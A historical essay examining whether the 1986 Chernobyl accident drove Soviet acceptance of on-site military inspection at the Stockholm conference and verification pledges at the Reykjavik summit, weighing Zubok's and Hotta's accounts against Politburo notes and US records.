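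But Gorbachev made the same comparison in private, where he had no foreign audience to impress. His foreign policy aide Anatoly Chernyaev took notes at Politburo meetings. In Chernyaev's *CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986* (1986), Gorbachev warns that one or two more such accidents would be worse for the country than a total nuclear war. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session* (1986) records him on 3 July describing the accident as close to the use of a weapon of mass destruction. Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, said much the same, and added that inspectors had found radiation problems on Soviet submarines and poorly stored nuclear warheads.

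The Politburo was truly alarmed, but in these meetings its alarm was about power stations. Its members argued about whether to shut down Chernobyl-type reactors, where to build new ones and whom to punish. None of the notes mentions arms inspectors. The published records are incomplete, so someone may have raised the subject, but it clearly did not preoccupy the Politburo that summer. In his May address, Gorbachev had said that the accident strengthened the leadership's belief in the foreign policy the party congress had already adopted in February, which included abolishing nuclear weapons.

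The historian Vladislav Zubok gives the accident a larger role. In Boston Review he describes Gorbachev as a newcomer to nuclear matters who took control of the arsenal calmly and only later came to feel something like moral revulsion at it. Gorbachev had read a report on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet, and in a simulated attack he refused to press the button even for training. He also wanted to spend less on arms so that he could reform the economy. In Zubok's view, SDI held him back because he could not dismiss it as a long-term threat. Chernobyl then "forced his hand". The mobilization of troops and the resettlement of whole districts reminded senior officials of the Second World War. Chernobyl led Soviet leaders to doubt the lesson they had drawn from that war, that they should arm and keep secrets.

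Zubok's best evidence from the time is Gorbachev's conversation with Richard Nixon, who visited Moscow that summer. Gorbachev told him that a country gained nothing by arming itself alone, because the weaker side could set off its bombs on its own territory and slowly kill its adversary along with itself. The argument was new for Gorbachev, and fallout from Chernobyl had just given him a reason to make it. By this reasoning, nuclear weapons endangered both countries whoever owned more of them. Still, Gorbachev had already said in his speech to the February congress that countries depended on each other for their security. The accident probably made him more certain and more impatient, but it is harder to argue that it changed his direction.

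### The cost of secrecy

On 3 July Gorbachev asked the head of the weather service why the leadership had first learned about the radioactive cloud from the Swedes. The answers he heard that day were mainly about Soviet institutions. Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary for energy, complained of the "super-secretiveness" of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran much of the nuclear industry and made the country's nuclear warheads. Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov said that people at every level had concealed defects. He wanted to give the state's nuclear safety inspectors an absolute right of access, because nobody was letting them in anywhere.

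Ryzhkov was in effect asking for on-site inspection by Soviet inspectors. A leadership that could not trust its own ministries had a reason to value outside checks. Gorbachev went further and told the Politburo to give the world as much information as possible. He said secrets would only harm the Soviet Union in this case, especially since Western governments already knew the facts. But his condition that "whatever is not a specifically military issue should not be kept secret" exempted the very things arms inspectors would want to see.

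Others in the room cared more about reputation. Yegor Ligachev, the second-ranking party leader, said that the country had shown the world it could cope alone and that the West had wanted to discredit the Soviet leadership. Shcherbina said his experts had warned that an international inspection would leave the reactor "ostracized". In late August Soviet specialists gave foreign colleagues in Vienna a detailed account of the accident, and the CIA reported that Western experts largely accepted it. This new openness was partly a way to win back foreign confidence, and the government never released the same account to its own public.

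The Chernobyl accident was also unusually hard to keep secret, because wind carried radioactive material into other countries, where anyone with a radiation monitor could detect it. A missile in a shed gives off no such trace, so a government could conclude from the accident that it should stop hiding reactor fires but keep hiding missiles. The record of 3 July fits that narrower conclusion better than it fits a general shift to openness.

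### What Gorbachev and Shevardnadze said later

The strongest statements about Chernobyl come from later recollections. Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, said that it "tore the blindfold from our eyes" and convinced the leadership that politics and morality had to go together. Gorbachev (2006) wrote in an article for the twentieth anniversary that the accident had opened his eyes like nothing else, and that he had come to divide his life into the years before and after it. He added that one SS-18 missile could contain a hundred Chernobyls.

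Both men were by then famous for ending the Cold War, and a moral awakening suited that story. Gorbachev's article is more useful where he departs from it. He rejected the claim that the clean-up had made the arms race unaffordable, and pointed out that he had already proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986, three months before the accident. He also still denied that the Politburo had concealed anything, which makes him a poor witness on whether Chernobyl taught him that secrecy was harmful. Neither man connected the accident to inspectors in these statements, but Zubok argues that Gorbachev's resolve after Chernobyl led to the Soviet acceptance of inspection at Stockholm in August 1986.

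### Treaties, reactor visits and seismic stations

The accident had its clearest effect on nuclear safety. In May Gorbachev called for an international system of warning and mutual help, and in *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev* (1986), addressed to the IAEA's director general Hans Blix, he proposed putting the obligations into one or more conventions. He also suggested that the agency write safety recommendations for power stations, with international verification of compliance "where appropriate". The White House responded quickly. In *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes* (1986), issued on 14 May, Larry Speakes said Gorbachev's suggestions deserved the most serious consideration and that the United States strongly supported prompt reporting of accidents.

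On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, IAEA member states adopted two conventions, neither of which gives anyone a right to inspect. The first requires a government to promptly report a reactor accident that could send radioactive material across a border, and to say when, where and how it happened. Reporting a nuclear weapon accident is optional. The second covers emergency help. A government receives help only if it asks, and it directs that help on its own territory.

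The two governments came close to recognizing reactor accidents as a shared danger. Each had said publicly that accidents threatened everyone, and each knew the other's position. Within months they agreed on notification of accidents and help in responding to them, but safety inspections remained voluntary. In 1988 the Soviet Union invited an IAEA team to review the Rovno power station in Ukraine. The team gave advice but could not enforce it.

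On 28 May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to set up seismic stations near both countries' nuclear test sites. The Reagan administration was not a party to it. By July American scientists were recording ground movements in Kazakhstan, within a few hundred kilometres of the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. The old technical objection to a complete test ban was that distant stations could not identify weak explosions, but instruments this close can pick them up. The Soviet Union was not testing at the time, so the Americans had no Soviet explosions to record.

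The agreement came only a month after the accident, and the new urgency in Moscow may have helped. But Gorbachev had good reason to welcome American scientists even without Chernobyl. He had already accepted inspection in principle in December 1985, when he offered American inspectors access to the test sites. He was also campaigning for a test ban that Reagan did not want, and having American scientists in Kazakhstan undercut the argument that nobody could verify one.

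### The opposite lesson in the West

In Western capitals the accident made Soviet promises about inspection harder to believe. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said the attempted cover-up showed the importance of strict verification in any arms agreement with Moscow. The Los Angeles Times agreed and asked whether a government that hid a civilian accident would let foreigners freely investigate suspected treaty violations. It cited the view of Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist who had helped build Soviet nuclear weapons, that the closed nature of Soviet society was a major barrier to arms control. The newspaper itself argued that secrecy fed the arms race because governments that could not see what Moscow was building assumed the worst and armed accordingly.

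The Soviet government announced that two people had died at Chernobyl. An American memorandum recorded that the entire U.S. intelligence community thought this figure preposterous, but it was correct for the first day. Analysts had estimated that about a hundred people were near the reactor, but only a small night shift had been on duty. On 14 May, Gorbachev complained bitterly about Western reports of thousands of dead and mass graves. His government had left itself no way to disprove them, because nobody outside could check its figures and few people trusted its word. A country falsely accused of breaking a treaty would face the same problem, and inspectors could help it disprove the accusation.

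The address did little to repair the damage. The British embassy in Moscow reported that it contained little new information and "no real hint of apology", according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Chernobyl* (2017). In Washington, Jack Matlock of the National Security Council staff called the Soviet handling of the accident a "PR fiasco". He thought the United States could benefit indirectly, but advised against exploiting it too openly, since that might alienate Europeans and corner Gorbachev before further negotiations.

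Reagan had already put the American demand for strict verification to Gorbachev in February, before Chernobyl. The accident gave that demand a vivid new justification just as Gorbachev was trying to persuade the West that he meant his offers. Western distrust and Gorbachev's wish to be believed both increased the pressure on Moscow to turn a general promise into specific terms. According to a draft in Matlock's files at the Reagan Library, apparently from August 1986, if Gorbachev meant what he said about verification, he should show it "by accepting U.S. proposals".

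## The Soviet decision to accept inspection at Stockholm in August 1986

On 19 August 1986, less than four months after the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet delegate Oleg Grinevsky told the other 34 delegations in Stockholm that the Soviet Union could agree to on-site inspection of military activities on its territory. His government had resisted this demand since the talks began. No other Soviet agreement to admit foreign officers followed the accident so closely, so if Chernobyl changed Soviet policy on arms inspectors, the effect should be easiest to find in this decision.

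### What the 35 states were negotiating

At the Stockholm Conference, which opened in January 1984, the Soviet Union and its allies proposed nuclear-free zones, a ban on chemical weapons in Europe, cuts in military budgets and a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. NATO proposed that each state announce its large military exercises in advance, invite observers, and admit inspectors if another state suspected it of hiding something. Robert Barry, the chief American delegate, told a congressional hearing that these rules would make military activity more predictable and make it harder to intimidate a neighbour with manoeuvres (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, 1986).

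The Helsinki Final Act already asked governments to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops, but in the Soviet Union this applied only to a strip of territory 250 km deep. In September 1981, when the Solidarity movement was challenging Poland's government, about 100,000 Soviet troops took part in an exercise called Zapad-81. The United States protested that the Soviet Union had not given notice. Soviet officials replied that the exercise had taken place outside the strip.

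Advance notice reassures a neighbour only if the neighbour can check it. A government that detects unannounced tanks near its border needs to learn within a day or two whether they are there for an exercise or an invasion. American satellites might show which, but most of the 35 states had no satellites. Barry therefore called inspection the only form of verification available to all of them, and told the Soviets that the United States would not sign an agreement without it.

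At the opening session, Andrei Gromyko, then still foreign minister, had dismissed the demand for inspection as "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*. Even after Gorbachev endorsed inspection in January 1986, his diplomats in Stockholm said that he had meant inspection for disarmament agreements, and that it was not "appropriate" for confidence-building measures.

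In written answers to questions from a hearing on 25 March 1986, Barry predicted that the Soviets would eventually accept inspection because they wanted an agreement. They hoped the conference would go on to a second stage on disarmament, which they could not expect if the first stage failed. The answers are undated, so Barry may have written them after the accident, but his reasoning did not depend on it.

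### The dispute inside the Soviet government

Tsukasa Hotta's *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (2021) attributes the Soviet decision to Gorbachev, his foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and Grinevsky. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West when he took office in March 1985, but he had no concrete plan, and Gromyko continued the old foreign policy until Shevardnadze replaced him that July. Shevardnadze had no diplomatic experience, so he relied on his subordinates' ideas more than Gromyko had. This gave negotiators abroad more freedom, and Grinevsky could now send proposals to a minister willing to listen.

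Even so, Soviet diplomacy changed little at first. Hotta describes a gap in early 1986 between Gorbachev's ambitious announcements and what his negotiators did. The military and the KGB wanted to keep foreigners away from Soviet forces, and the foreign ministry was in a long, quiet fight with the General Staff.

On 28 May, a month after the accident, Gorbachev told senior diplomats and ambassadors in a closed speech that recent events had confirmed the country's strategic goals, and that they must now learn quickly to turn ideas into concrete actions. Zubok, in Boston Review, quotes another passage, in which Gorbachev called world war "the absolute evil" and placed peace above every other value. The speech put pressure on officials to close the gap that Hotta describes. But in the published extract, Gorbachev presents the task as carrying out an existing policy more energetically, much as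 he had in his television address two weeks earlier.

Gorbachev was also challenging military secrecy elsewhere that summer. At a Politburo meeting on 24 July, he complained that the armed forces had dug themselves in at Vladivostok, a Pacific naval port closed to foreigners, and asked his colleagues to think about opening it. He wanted the Soviet Union to play a more active part in the Pacific, and the city's closure hindered this. The published notes of the meeting's discussion of Vladivostok do not mention Chernobyl.

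The published notes of Politburo meetings from late July to early October also contain no debate about inspection at Stockholm. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because the book prints about a third of the material its editors collected, and the note-takers left out many items on each agenda. The notes therefore don't show when Gorbachev made his ruling or what reasons he gave for it.

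Zubok writes that Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, and other officers tried to resist on-site inspection, but their resistance soon collapsed after the political leaders invoked military and party discipline. Akhromeyev had helped to draft the January plan in the belief that the Americans would refuse it. Now NATO was ready to accept inspection, and his own troops would be inspected.

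Officers outside the Soviet Union also objected. Lars-Erik Lundin, a Swedish diplomat, recalls that the military establishments of several countries strongly resisted inspection at Stockholm. Western governments had demanded inspectors for years, but their own armies would have to receive them too.

### From the announcement to the agreement

Grinevsky's offer on 19 August was limited. The Soviet Union would accept one or two inspections a year and would not refuse any until it had reached that quota. Inspectors could check manoeuvres and transfers of forces that were large enough to require notice, but Grinevsky rejected a proposal to open all troop movements outside garrisons. The Soviets had earlier insisted on a permanent body for consultations, and some NATO governments had considered agreeing to one to make inspection easier for Moscow to accept. But Barry told Congress that the Soviets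 had accepted inspection without it.

At the end of August Akhromeyev came to Stockholm to confirm the offer himself. No chief of the Soviet General Staff had ever visited a Western country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*. He addressed the conference in civilian clothes, as a deputy defence minister, then changed into uniform for a press conference. His presence made it harder for foreign governments to dismiss the offer as one Soviet diplomats had made without the army's consent. He also set out the army's conditions: two inspections a year, the use of Soviet aircraft, and no flights over restricted military areas.

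The choice of aircraft nearly stopped the agreement. NATO governments feared that a host might supply a faulty plane to obstruct an inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). They suggested using planes from neutral countries, with one navigator from the Soviet air force and one from the inspecting state. On 6–7 September, Moscow recalled Grinevsky and his military adviser, General Viktor Tatarnikov of the General Staff. A Soviet delegate complained that his side had made "one concession after another" and got nothing in return. That weekend, Shevardnadze told the Swiss foreign minister that neutral planes were acceptable, according to Swiss delegates cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Recalls Top Negotiators From Stockholm Security Talks*.

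But the Soviet delegation did not accept neutral planes. On 17 September, the New York Times reported that Washington was prepared to let inspectors use Soviet ones. Barry called the leak damaging, since the other side could read his instructions in a newspaper. He doubted that it had decided the issue, because Eastern negotiators had hardened their position a couple of days earlier and seemed to be planning to stall until the conference ran out of time. The General Staff may have been overruled on admitting inspectors and then got its way on whose planes they would use. This would fit Hotta's description of Soviet decision-making as improvised, although Shevardnadze could also have offered neutral planes as a bargaining tactic.

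The conference had to finish by 19 September, but the delegates stopped the clock that day and kept negotiating until Sunday the 21st. They spent the last three days arguing mainly about how large an exercise a state could hold without announcing it.

| Issue | Soviet position in August | NATO position | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections a state must accept each year | Two at most | Five | Three |
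| Aircraft for inspectors | Supplied by the host | Supplied by a neutral state | Chosen by agreement between host and inspecting state |
| Exercises that require advance notice | More than 18,000 troops | 6,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |

The rule on aircraft favoured the host, which could withhold its agreement until the inspectors accepted its plane. NATO did better on the number of inspections.

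### What inspectors could and could not see

Under the final document, any of the 35 states could demand an inspection in another if it doubted that state was following the rules. It had to give its reasons, but the host could not delay the visit by disputing them. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request. A team of up to four could then spend 48 hours in the area, on the ground, in the air or both, using its own maps, cameras and binoculars. Afterwards it had to send a report to every participating state.

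A host could refuse an inspection only if it had already received three that year, or one from the same country. This created a loophole, since a host's allies could fill the quota with friendly inspections. In a statement attached to the agreement, the participants promised not to use their alliances in this way.

The document also protected military secrets. A team of four inspectors could count tanks in a Soviet field, but had no right to enter military installations or other sensitive sites, or to look inside ships, vehicles and aircraft. Hosts were supposed to keep restricted areas as small as possible and not use them to hide an exercise. Soviet officers would accompany the inspectors everywhere and pass the inspectors' directions to the pilot, though an inspector could check the navigation instruments to confirm that the plane was where the crew said it was.

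This meant that Moscow conceded less than the word "inspection" suggests. The Los Angeles Times (1986) judged that the Soviets had given up very little of their own security and had improved their image in Europe. They remained secretive about much else, and their negotiators refused even to identify the divisions taking part in exercises. Western governments had been identifying theirs since 1975. But the agreement went further than any earlier Soviet offer, because another government could now choose a place deep inside the Soviet Union and send officers there within a day and a half.

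The rules took effect on 1 January 1987. They were politically binding, meaning governments had promised to follow them but had not signed a treaty. Barry expected that if inspectors found a violation, the other states would suspend some of their own obligations.

In the closing paragraphs, the 35 governments said that the measures were meant to reduce the danger of armed conflict and of "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities". In 1983 Andropov had described war through miscalculation as a common enemy, and now both alliances had put the idea in writing. War through miscalculation is close to a shared danger, and it resembles the war scare far more than it resembles a reactor accident.

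The new rules would have helped only partly in 1983. They would probably have required NATO to give six weeks' notice of the Autumn Forge airlift, but they would not have covered Able Archer, which involved no troops in the field. The West had also insisted on an exception for exercises called without warning to the troops. Governments had to announce these only when they began. NATO wanted to keep practising its response to a surprise attack, even though a sudden alert might frighten the other side.

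### Did Chernobyl cause the decision?

The timing fits Zubok's view that Gorbachev's resolve after Chernobyl produced the Stockholm agreement. Delegates began to see a decisive turn in the talks in June, about six weeks after the accident. In July the two alliances settled a long dispute over giving notice of air activities, and in August Moscow accepted inspectors. Zubok's account also helps explain why Gorbachev was willing to confront his generals over a conference that had attracted little attention. He had learned from the accident what Soviet institutions could hide from their leaders, and it had weakened the prestige of the people who ran the nuclear programme.

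But Zubok cites no document linking the accident to the decision on inspectors. Soviet policy at Stockholm had also begun to change before the accident in April. In his January programme, Gorbachev suggested leaving naval exercises for a later stage of the talks, which removed one of the main obstacles to agreement.

Hotta concludes that Chernobyl was not the decisive impetus, and explains the decision by who made it and how they defeated the opposition. This accounts well for two episodes that a leader's change of heart would not by itself explain. In the months after January, Gorbachev had endorsed inspection but his diplomats in Stockholm still argued against it. In September there was confusion when the foreign minister offered neutral planes and the delegation refused them.

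Hotta's three men had all been in place for about a year by the summer of 1986, so the conference timetable, rather than their alliance, explains why the breakthrough came in August. The talks had to end on 19 September, the day Shevardnadze was due to meet George Shultz in Washington to discuss a second summit. A larger conference would open in Vienna that November to review the Helsinki agreements, and a senior American delegate said that the Soviets wanted that conference to approve new talks on European disarmament. They knew they would not get those talks if Stockholm failed. The final session began in August, and it was their last chance to make a major concession while there was still time to work out the details.

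American pressure probably also mattered. Earlier in 1986 the United States had refused to approve the final document of a related meeting in Bern. Barry had been threatening to reject a weak agreement in Stockholm, and he thought that everyone believed him after Bern.

Although their conclusions differ, Zubok and Hotta both say that the armed forces resisted and that political leaders overruled them. Zubok mainly explains why Gorbachev was determined to get an agreement, while Hotta explains how that determination became policy.

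The evidence favours Hotta's view that Chernobyl was not decisive. Barry had good reasons, unrelated to the accident, to predict the concession, and the deadline explains its timing. Gorbachev treated the result as a diplomatic success. On 29 September, as he prepared for Reykjavik, he told his aides that other countries were turning towards the Soviet Union, both at the United Nations and in Stockholm. Without Chernobyl, Moscow would probably still have accepted some form of inspection by September, though perhaps after a longer fight with the generals or on narrower terms.

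Soviet records from the spring and summer of 1986 could overturn that judgment. The most useful would be the instructions Moscow sent to Grinevsky and the foreign ministry memorandum that first recommended accepting inspection. If officials drafted that memorandum before 26 April, the accident cannot have prompted it. If the instructions changed in May or June and the accompanying papers cited Chernobyl, Zubok's case would be much stronger. The record of the meeting at which Gorbachev overruled the General Staff would show whether anyone used the accident to answer the army's objections.

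Grinevsky and Akhromeyev both wrote memoirs, but recollections are weaker evidence on this question. Grinevsky had reason to exaggerate his own part in a famous success, and Akhromeyev had to explain why he gave way. Their accounts can help establish who opposed whom, but they are less reliable on whether Chernobyl changed anyone's mind, because Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had already described the accident as a turning point in the end of the Cold War by the time the two men wrote.

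## The Reykjavik summit and the pledge on verification

About three weeks after the Stockholm agreement, Gorbachev met Reagan in Reykjavik and offered on-site inspection of cuts in nuclear weapons. The offer went well beyond the Stockholm rules, which let foreign officers watch troops in the field but not enter military installations. Reagan had wanted such an offer for years. On the second day the two men came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but the summit collapsed over Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

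### What Gorbachev wanted from the meeting

Gorbachev had the idea for the summit in August 1986, on holiday in Crimea, because the arms talks in Geneva were making little progress. According to Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, the Soviet position changed in the last days before Gorbachev left. Marshal Akhromeyev and two senior diplomats had drafted instructions that Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy aide, thought too timid to surprise Reagan. Chernyaev wanted to open with a 50 percent cut in strategic weapons and the removal of all medium-range missiles from Europe, without counting British and French forces. Gorbachev rejected the draft and took most of Chernyaev's advice.

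Gorbachev told the Politburo that if they clung to old positions, they would be drawn into an arms race "beyond our strength", and that the Soviet Union was already at the limit of what it could do. He feared losing a competition with the United States, and that fear had as much to do with money and technology as with nuclear war. But he also repeatedly told the officials preparing for the summit that his ultimate goal was to eliminate nuclear weapons. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) points out that American analysts missed this completely. A White House specialist predicted that Gorbachev would be coy, and Shultz told Reagan to expect no more than preparations for a later summit in the United States.

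### "By any means necessary"

Reagan raised verification on the morning of 11 October, before Gorbachev had presented his proposals. He said it would probably be one of the most difficult subjects and quoted a Russian proverb, "trust but verify". Gorbachev smiled and said he knew it. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), the American notes of that session, Gorbachev agreed that both sides had to be confident of compliance. After setting out his proposals, he said the Soviet Union would carry out verification "by any means necessary including on site inspection" and that he expected the same approach from the United States.

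The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), another American record, records Reagan's demands that afternoon on medium-range missiles. The two sides would exchange accurate data before and after the reductions, and observers would watch the missiles being destroyed. Each side would then monitor the other's remaining missiles and related facilities, partly through on-site inspection. Reagan also wanted stricter checks on two unratified 1970s treaties limiting underground nuclear explosions.

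Gorbachev replied that now the talks were getting down to specifics, the Soviets would want verification "three times more" than the Americans. The next morning, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he said that without agreement on strict verification it would be impossible to reduce strategic or medium-range weapons at all. He was making inspection a condition of disarmament, whereas Soviet diplomats in the 1950s had insisted that disarmament come first.

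He said verification had become an acute question because the two countries were entering the stage of real disarmament. Secret weapons matter more as arsenals shrink. Fifty hidden missiles would add little to a force of thousands, but they might let one country dictate terms to another that had destroyed all its missiles. A government planning very deep cuts therefore has good reason to want inspectors on its rival's territory, even if it doesn't trust the rival or share its view of the danger.

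The leaders also saw briefly why exchanging data was useful. Gorbachev handed Reagan a sheet listing both countries' nuclear forces, proposed halving every figure, and remarked that the president now had all the Soviet secrets. Reagan noticed that the sheet listed more than 500 American bombers, and said that only a little over 200 of them worked and the rest were old.

### What the experts settled overnight

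Each leader sent a team of arms experts to work at eight that evening. Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator, led the Americans and Akhromeyev led the Soviets. According to the Wilson Center's translation of the Soviet record, *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986* (1986), Nitze repeated Reagan's three demands on medium-range missiles. Akhromeyev thought the two sides should not write down verification measures for those missiles alone, since strategic weapons needed them too. Nitze agreed that the principles should be the same for all weapons. Akhromeyev then accepted the three-part scheme in principle but said the wording was another matter.

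Six weeks earlier, at Stockholm, the marshal had insisted on limiting inspections to two a year and flying the inspectors in Soviet aircraft. Now he told Nitze that his side was no less interested in verification than the Americans. He thought the two countries had already built some trust by exchanging detailed figures on strategic weapons.

By morning the group had an outline for halving strategic arsenals. It could not agree on Soviet medium-range missiles in Asia, so the leaders settled that themselves. Neither country would keep medium-range missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could have 100 warheads in Asia, and the United States could have 100 on its own territory. Reagan worried that the Soviets might move their mobile SS-20s back west. Gorbachev answered that the agreement would be verifiable and that moving even one missile could nullify it.

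The experts left the hard parts of inspection for later, including which sites inspectors could enter, how often, and how much notice the host country would get. Nitze also warned that limits on cruise missiles at sea would be very difficult to verify.

### Why inspectors could not solve the SDI problem

The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against ballistic missiles, and its Article 5 banned the development, testing and deployment of systems based in space. Gorbachev wanted both countries to promise that for ten years they would stay in the treaty and confine work on space defences to laboratories. American officials denied that the treaty clearly prohibited tests of new technology outside the laboratory.

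Reagan wanted SDI as protection in case a madman like Hitler built nuclear weapons after the superpowers had disarmed. He pointed out that countries had kept their gas masks after outlawing poison gas, and that poison gas had come back. He also wanted SDI to protect each side if verification failed and the other cheated. He offered to share the technology and to let Soviet representatives watch any tests that went beyond the treaty's limits. He also proposed eliminating all ballistic missiles before either side deployed defences, so that neither could strike first and use its defences to block retaliation.

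Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's offer to share SDI. He said that the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union equipment for milk factories, and that sharing SDI would be a second American revolution. Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought its benefits would not go to others.

The Soviet side gave more than one account of what it feared. Gorbachev said that SDI did not currently worry him militarily, because the Soviet Union could respond in a different and cheaper way. Akhromeyev told Nitze that an American defence could allow the United States to launch a nuclear strike without suffering retaliation. He added that an uncontrolled arms race lasting decades worried him no less.

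A background paper for the summit, which Holloway published, supports the longer-term worry. It forecast that space-based defences would not be fully deployed until after 2010, but estimated that Soviet research was four or five years behind. It also acknowledged that, for lack of reliable information, it might have somewhat exaggerated certain American weapons. Better access might have corrected such mistakes, but it would not have removed the main Soviet objection.

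Akhromeyev told Nitze he agreed with American leaders, who often said that agreements should rest on verification and not on trust. But he argued that each side then also needed a guarantee of its security. Inspectors can discover whether a government is secretly keeping banned missiles, but they are much less use against a weapon that a government is developing openly and believes it has a right to test. Soviet leaders already knew that Reagan intended to build SDI, so the two sides could agree on inspection and still be unable to agree on disarmament.

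Georgy Arbatov, another member of the Soviet team, told Nitze that the American proposals required "an exceptional level of trust" and that his side could not accept them. The proposals would have required the Soviet Union to scrap its missiles while the United States continued work on a system that might one day neutralize any that remained.

### The last session

On the afternoon of 12 October the leaders compared two drafts. Both would halve strategic weapons by the end of 1991. Over the following five years, the Soviet draft would eliminate all strategic weapons, while the American draft would eliminate only ballistic missiles. The difference mattered because the American draft allowed bombers, and Akhromeyev had told Nitze that the Soviet Union planned to have far fewer of them than the United States.

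While they were trying to clear up this difference, Reagan said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons, including cruise missiles and battlefield weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." This exchange is from the American notes of the session, the US State Department's *Cold War* (1986). Reagan had earlier imagined the two of them returning to Iceland in ten years, each carrying his country's last nuclear missile, and giving a party for the whole world.

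Gorbachev then returned to the ABM Treaty and said he could not do without the word "laboratory". Reagan refused. He had promised the American people he would not give up SDI, and he said conservatives who had criticized the Soviet Union for years were already "kicking his brains out". Gorbachev said people would call him a fool if he went home having agreed to cut missiles while the Americans tested space weapons. Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favour. Gorbachev replied that he would have understood a request to buy American grain, but this was a matter of principle, and they gathered their papers and left.

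Neither Reagan nor Gorbachev objected to inspectors in this session. Reagan had said he assumed verification would assure both sides that no ballistic missiles remained after ten years.

### Alarm at how close they had come

Many American officials were more alarmed by the near-agreement than by its failure. Some had distrusted the negotiations from the start. Officials close to Weinberger and Perle suspected Nitze of wanting to trade away SDI for an arms agreement, according to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*. On 14 October two members of the National Security Council staff prepared talking points, quoted in *Editorial Note*, that called SDI the lever that had made the Soviets talk seriously about deep cuts. If the staff members were right, Gorbachev came to Reykjavik because of American pressure, and giving up SDI would have removed his reason to bargain.

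On 3 November Reagan signed a directive on following up the summit. It kept the goal of eliminating ballistic missiles but left out what he and Shultz had said about abolishing all nuclear weapons, as Savranskaya and Blanton point out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected even to the smaller goal, warning that the United States would need to spend far more on conventional forces if it gave up its ballistic missiles. In the same weeks the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran and money for Nicaraguan rebels, weakened Reagan and led to his national security adviser's departure.

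The NATO allies were also worried, because they relied on American nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet advantage in troops and tanks, and Reagan had offered to give those weapons up without consulting them. Margaret Thatcher went to see him at Camp David in mid-November. In a joint statement, they gave priority to a treaty on medium-range missiles, a 50 percent cut in strategic weapons and a ban on chemical weapons, all with effective verification. They also reaffirmed that NATO needed a nuclear deterrent.

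The inspection part of the Reykjavik talks survived the failure of the proposal to abolish nuclear weapons. Western governments that wanted to keep those weapons could still support inspectors for a smaller treaty.

### Moscow unties the package

On the flight home Gorbachev said he was now even more of an optimist. He thought he understood Reagan's domestic difficulties and saw that the president was not entirely free to decide. At the Politburo on 14 October he accused Reagan of "extreme primitivism" and "a caveman outlook", but he also called the summit a breakthrough from which the struggle to ban nuclear weapons could begin. In reporting to the Politburo he compared the shock of Reykjavik to Chernobyl. The comparison conveys how much the summit had shaken him, but being shaken was not in itself a reason to admit inspectors.

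Gorbachev had told Reagan that his proposals were a package, so without agreement on SDI there would be no missile treaty, and therefore no missile inspectors. On 30 October the Politburo discussed letting the Americans test SDI components in the air and at test sites on the ground, but not in space. Gromyko considered this a serious concession. But when Shevardnadze offered new proposals on the ABM Treaty in early November, Shultz refused to discuss them.

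On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would sign a separate treaty on medium-range missiles without waiting for agreement on SDI. This let negotiators act on the Reykjavik pledge. The leaders had already agreed to remove the missiles from Europe, and the experts had agreed in principle on data exchange, observed destruction and on-site inspection. Gorbachev would also have found it awkward to withdraw a promise he had made directly to the American president. Within weeks each side had presented a draft treaty.

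Alexander Yakovlev, a party secretary and one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, had urged the change in a memorandum that February. He argued that Reagan had less than two years left in office and that the 1988 election campaign would soon make it harder for him to conclude a treaty. If Moscow held out for a deal on SDI, it might get nothing from Reagan and have to start again with his successor.

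This explains the timing better than fear does, because Gorbachev feared nuclear war and an arms race just as much in October, when he refused to break up the package, as he did in February. By February, Washington had rejected his compromises on SDI and Reagan's term was running out. Soviet scientists had also told Gorbachev that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a missile defence cheaply, which made it less risky to leave SDI unresolved.

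Fear of the United States gave Gorbachev a strong motive for this particular treaty, in addition to the reason Yakovlev gave him not to wait. Savranskaya and Blanton report in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that, in a session preparing for the summit, he called the Pershing II "a gun pressed to our temple". American specialists doubted that the missile had the range or accuracy to destroy the Soviet leadership, but Soviet leaders never believed them. A treaty on medium-range missiles would remove the Pershing II whatever happened to SDI.

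### Did the summit create a shared danger?

Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted to abolish nuclear weapons before they went to Iceland. Reagan had said so publicly in 1983, and Gorbachev had presented his plan in January 1986. Savranskaya and Blanton write that Gorbachev discovered at Geneva in 1985 that Reagan was an abolitionist, and that this made him more enthusiastic about the plan. Both leaders therefore already believed in the danger when they arrived at Reykjavik, where each learned how far the other was prepared to go because of it.

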